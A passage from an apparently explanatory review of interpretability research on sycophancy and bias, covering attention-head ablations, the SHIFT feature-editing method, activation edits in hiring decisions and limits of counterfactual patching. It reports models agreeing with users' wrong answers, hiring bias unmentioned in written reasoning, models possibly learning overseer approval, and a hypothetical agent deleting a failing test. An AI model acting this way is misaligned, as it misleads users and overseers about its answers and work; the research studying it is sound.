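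Ablating a small set of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten were the same, and the correlation across the early heads fell to 0.27. Some of the heads specific to this case carried the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

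Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, located sycophancy with a different contrast, comparing prompts in which the user's opinion was wrong with prompts in which it was right. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between the two, then did the same with true and false statements that involved no user. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared 40 to 87% of their top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of 15. Path patching in that model showed that the connections between heads also had closely matching effects in the two tasks (r = 0.993).

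Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that the model agrees with the user despite it. The first part of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the accuracy result. If the model relied on these heads to recognise false statements, silencing them should have lowered accuracy, unless other components carry the same information. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% before and after silencing, which is uninformative if the test asks whether statements are true or false, because guessing would score the same.

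Ablating the heads Chen and colleagues found makes a model less sycophantic, while ablating the ones Pandey found makes it more so. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difference in the prompts compared. By their account, comparing wrong opinions with right ones probably finds heads that respond to truth, while comparing an opinion with no opinion finds heads that respond to the opinion. The location of sycophancy depends on the counterfactual prompt, as the location of gender bias did in GPT-2 small.

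### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Ideas also travelled from safety research back to fairness. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that fairness researchers published in 2019. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so the labels do not indicate which of the two the classifier should learn.

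Their method, called SHIFT, removes the unintended cue without any new labels. The classifier reads the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and SHIFT edits the features that sparse autoencoders find in them. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers, and keep the most important ones. Here there were 67.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words whose probabilities change when it is set to zero. Then judge whether the feature is relevant to the profession.
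3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67, including some that promote female-associated language.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biographies with those features still disabled.

The first step uses an indirect effect, but there is no counterfactual biography to supply the replacement value. The researchers therefore estimated what would happen if the feature were zero:

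effect = m(biography, feature set to 0) − m(biography)

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. They approximated this effect by averaging gradients over ten steps. Zeroing identifies every feature that helps with the label, whether through gender or profession, which is why a person has to sort them afterwards.

Marks and colleagues tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

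| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them automatically with access to the balanced labels, and better for the worst-performing group. Editing neurons instead of features worked much less well, and people could interpret almost none of the neurons. Stereotypes are entangled with factual gender, which spoiled many edits to language models, but this does little harm here because the classifier has no legitimate use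 for gender.

Marks and colleagues chose this extreme case because it resembles a problem in training advanced models with human feedback. If evaluators reward whatever they approve of, "desirable behaviour" and "overseer approval" may predict the reward equally well throughout training. Researchers then can't tell from labelled examples which of the two the model has learned, just as no biography in the training set distinguishes being a professor from being a man. They might be able to tell by examining the model's internals.

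The comparison has limits. Marks and colleagues built the gender cue into the data and also judged the features, so they knew what to look for, although the method doesn't require that knowledge. A gender feature is also easy to recognise from a list of words, while a feature that represents an evaluator's approval might not be. The autoencoders left between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so they could miss a cue.

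The nurse and professor task has become a benchmark. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT gets better results with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time.

### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a more realistic task than classifying two professions. They asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using real résumés from information technology and changing only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Economists had tested employers with such pairs of résumés in 2003.

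The models showed almost no bias when a short prompt told them not to discriminate, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, even though the prompts kept the same warnings against discrimination. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. Three commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9% when given a description of Meta's culture and told to answer only yes or no.

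Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused this, but removing it made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the instruction about the top 10% brought it back. The bias was not visible in the written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

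Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. For race and gender separately, they did the following at each layer:

1. Run the model on a set of invented decision scenarios and average the activations for each of the two groups, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
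3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model reads a real application, replace every activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

If the averages for men and women were 7 and 3 along the gender direction, the midpoint would be 5, and activations at 6.4 and 2 would both move to 5. All applications would then have the same value along this direction. DAMA, the earlier projection method, would instead set the value to zero. In preliminary tests, zeroing left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

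The edit reduced the bias to less than 1% in most settings and below 2.5% in all. It also worked when the résumé revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, which has few white alumni. The researchers acknowledge that a college may also signal other things, such as prestige, but they had derived the race direction from unrelated scenarios that stated race or suggested it through a name, and removing it still reduced the gap. The edit lowered the four models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

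This is the most practical result of the exchange between the two fields, but it depends little on locating components. The researchers applied the edit at every token and every layer, so they didn't have to find out where the model uses gender. The method also requires access to the activations, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

Fairness researchers have borrowed from safety work on written reasoning too. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) adapts a 2023 test of whether a model's answer really depends on its stated reasoning. It takes two versions of a yes-or-no question that differ in a sensitive attribute, cuts the model's reasoning for each into ten parts, and makes the model answer after every part. The bias at each stage is

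gap = P(yes, first version) − P(yes, second version)

This again uses a matched pair with two possible answers, but it traces the bias through the text the model writes rather than through its layers.

### Whether the number measures harm

Fairness researchers distinguish allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harms, such as a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal. Vig and colleagues classify the bias they studied as representational. Their ratio shows that GPT-2 gives "she" a higher probability than "he" after a prompt about a nurse, but it doesn't measure how often users would meet that stereotype in practice or whether the model would treat a male applicant for a nursing job unfairly.

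*Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls short artificial tests of this kind "trick tests" and compares three of them with three tasks in which a model writes longer texts. It cites a survey in which 17% of bias benchmarks were specifically about gender and occupation. Simple tests can mislead: in the hiring study, the same models looked fair with short prompts and biased with realistic ones. The bias also favoured women in a technical field, though one would expect a model that assumes engineers are men to favour men.

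Small changes to a bias test can also change its result. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, measured how strongly occupations predict gendered words. The association was much weaker when the researchers counted only "male" and "female" than when they included other gendered terms. Across different prompts and terms, they found no consistent relation between bias and model size, whereas Vig and colleagues had found that bias on Winobias mostly grew with size.

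None of this matters for a paper that only tests whether a circuit reproduces the ratio. The risk is that a reader will later take "the gender bias circuit" to mean the part of the model that causes unfair treatment. *Whose fairness?* (2026), an analysis of 692 publications on AI bias, warns that researchers may adopt definitions of fairness from a narrow set of settings as if they applied everywhere. The nurse prompts could easily become an example. They are English sentences with two pronouns, and method developers now choose them largely because earlier method developers did.

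### Two answers, and more than two genders

Vig and colleagues tested "they" alongside "he" and "she". Its probability was low but fairly steady. After "The [profession] said that", DistilGPT2 gave "they" a probability between 0.2% and 4.2%, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he". The total effects for "they" were also much more alike across models, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four from DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 large.

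Most later circuit work dropped this part of the study. The logit difference compares two tokens, and leaving out "they" is easier than changing the measure. Karvonen and Marks face a similar restriction because their edit moves activations to the midpoint between two groups. They acknowledge that their study covers only Black and white, male and female applicants, and suggest editing a subspace with several directions instead of a single direction.

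Two numbers would be enough to include "they" in a patching experiment:

log(p(he) / p(she)) and log(p(they) / (p(he) + p(she)))

One metric measures the balance between "he" and "she", and a second measures how readily the model avoids both. A component could then have a separate effect on each metric. Because "they" may refer to several people, the prompts would also have to rule out the plural.

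### Similar individuals

The individual-fairness measures in the 2020 study had even less influence. Besides the total variation distance, Vig and colleagues tried the logarithm of the largest factor by which either pronoun's probability changes. When the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, "she" falls from 88% after "nurse" to 7% after "man", a factor of about 12.4, so this distance is log 12.4 ≈ 2.5.

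Both measures count any difference between the two predictions as unfair, but a good model should treat "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" differently, since only one of them specifies a gender. Suppose a model had no stereotype and gave each pronoun 50% after "nurse", but still gave "he" 93% after "man". The total variation distance would be 0.43, so the model would count as unfair because its predictions reflect the meaning of "man".

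The principle of individual fairness fits résumés much better. Two applications that differ only in the name are similar, so the 63 decisions that changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender are clear violations of it. Circuit researchers also use distances between predictions, such as the KL divergence in ACDC, but they use them to compare a circuit with the full model. A small distance means that the circuit closely matches the model, whether or not the prediction is fair.

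### Behaviours without a one-word counterfactual

Few of the behaviours that worry safety researchers depend on one word:

| Behaviour | What the experimenter can change | What the experimenter can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting "she" after "nurse" | one word | two pronouns |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | one sentence with the user's opinion | two answer letters |
| Giving in to "Are you sure?" | the whole exchange after the first answer | two answer letters |
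| Relying on gender to classify biographies | no matched text in SHIFT | probability of the correct label |
| Cheating on the tests in a long programming task | nothing obvious | a sequence of actions |

The evidence becomes harder to interpret further down the table. For "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues compared the moment before the model's first answer with the moment before its second. The later text contains both the objection and the first answer, so a head may respond to either. The conversations in which the user proposed a particular wrong answer have the same problem, so this ambiguity probably doesn't explain why the two kinds of objection involve different heads.

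Larger differences between prompts also make the results of noising and denoising differ more, and in larger models the results can differ even more than in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two methods' rankings of heads in GPT-2 medium on the indirect object task with unrelated names. The correlation was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the task about the years of a war.

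Sometimes the counterfactual doesn't remove the behaviour. Wu and Barez removed the key information from exam questions to make counterfactual versions. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct favoured the right option more strongly in the altered version (a score of 0.39) than in the original (0.17). A patch from the altered question could then seem to restore a correct answer that the model had partly lost on the original.

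Researchers can work around a missing counterfactual, but each method has a limitation. They can zero a component, as SHIFT does, but must rely on people to judge what that component was for. They can average over two groups of texts, as in the hiring study, but this finds a direction without showing which components use it. They can also turn the behaviour into a multiple-choice question, as Chen and colleagues did with sycophancy, but that study leaves open whether the same heads matter in a long conversation.

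A programming agent might delete a failing test when it should fix the fault. An experimenter could stop the agent just before the deletion and compare the logits of two possible next commands. Patching might then show which attention heads favour deletion at that moment. But the model may have chosen the shortcut hundreds of tokens earlier, in a plan consistent with both commands, and no single replacement in the text would undo that choice.
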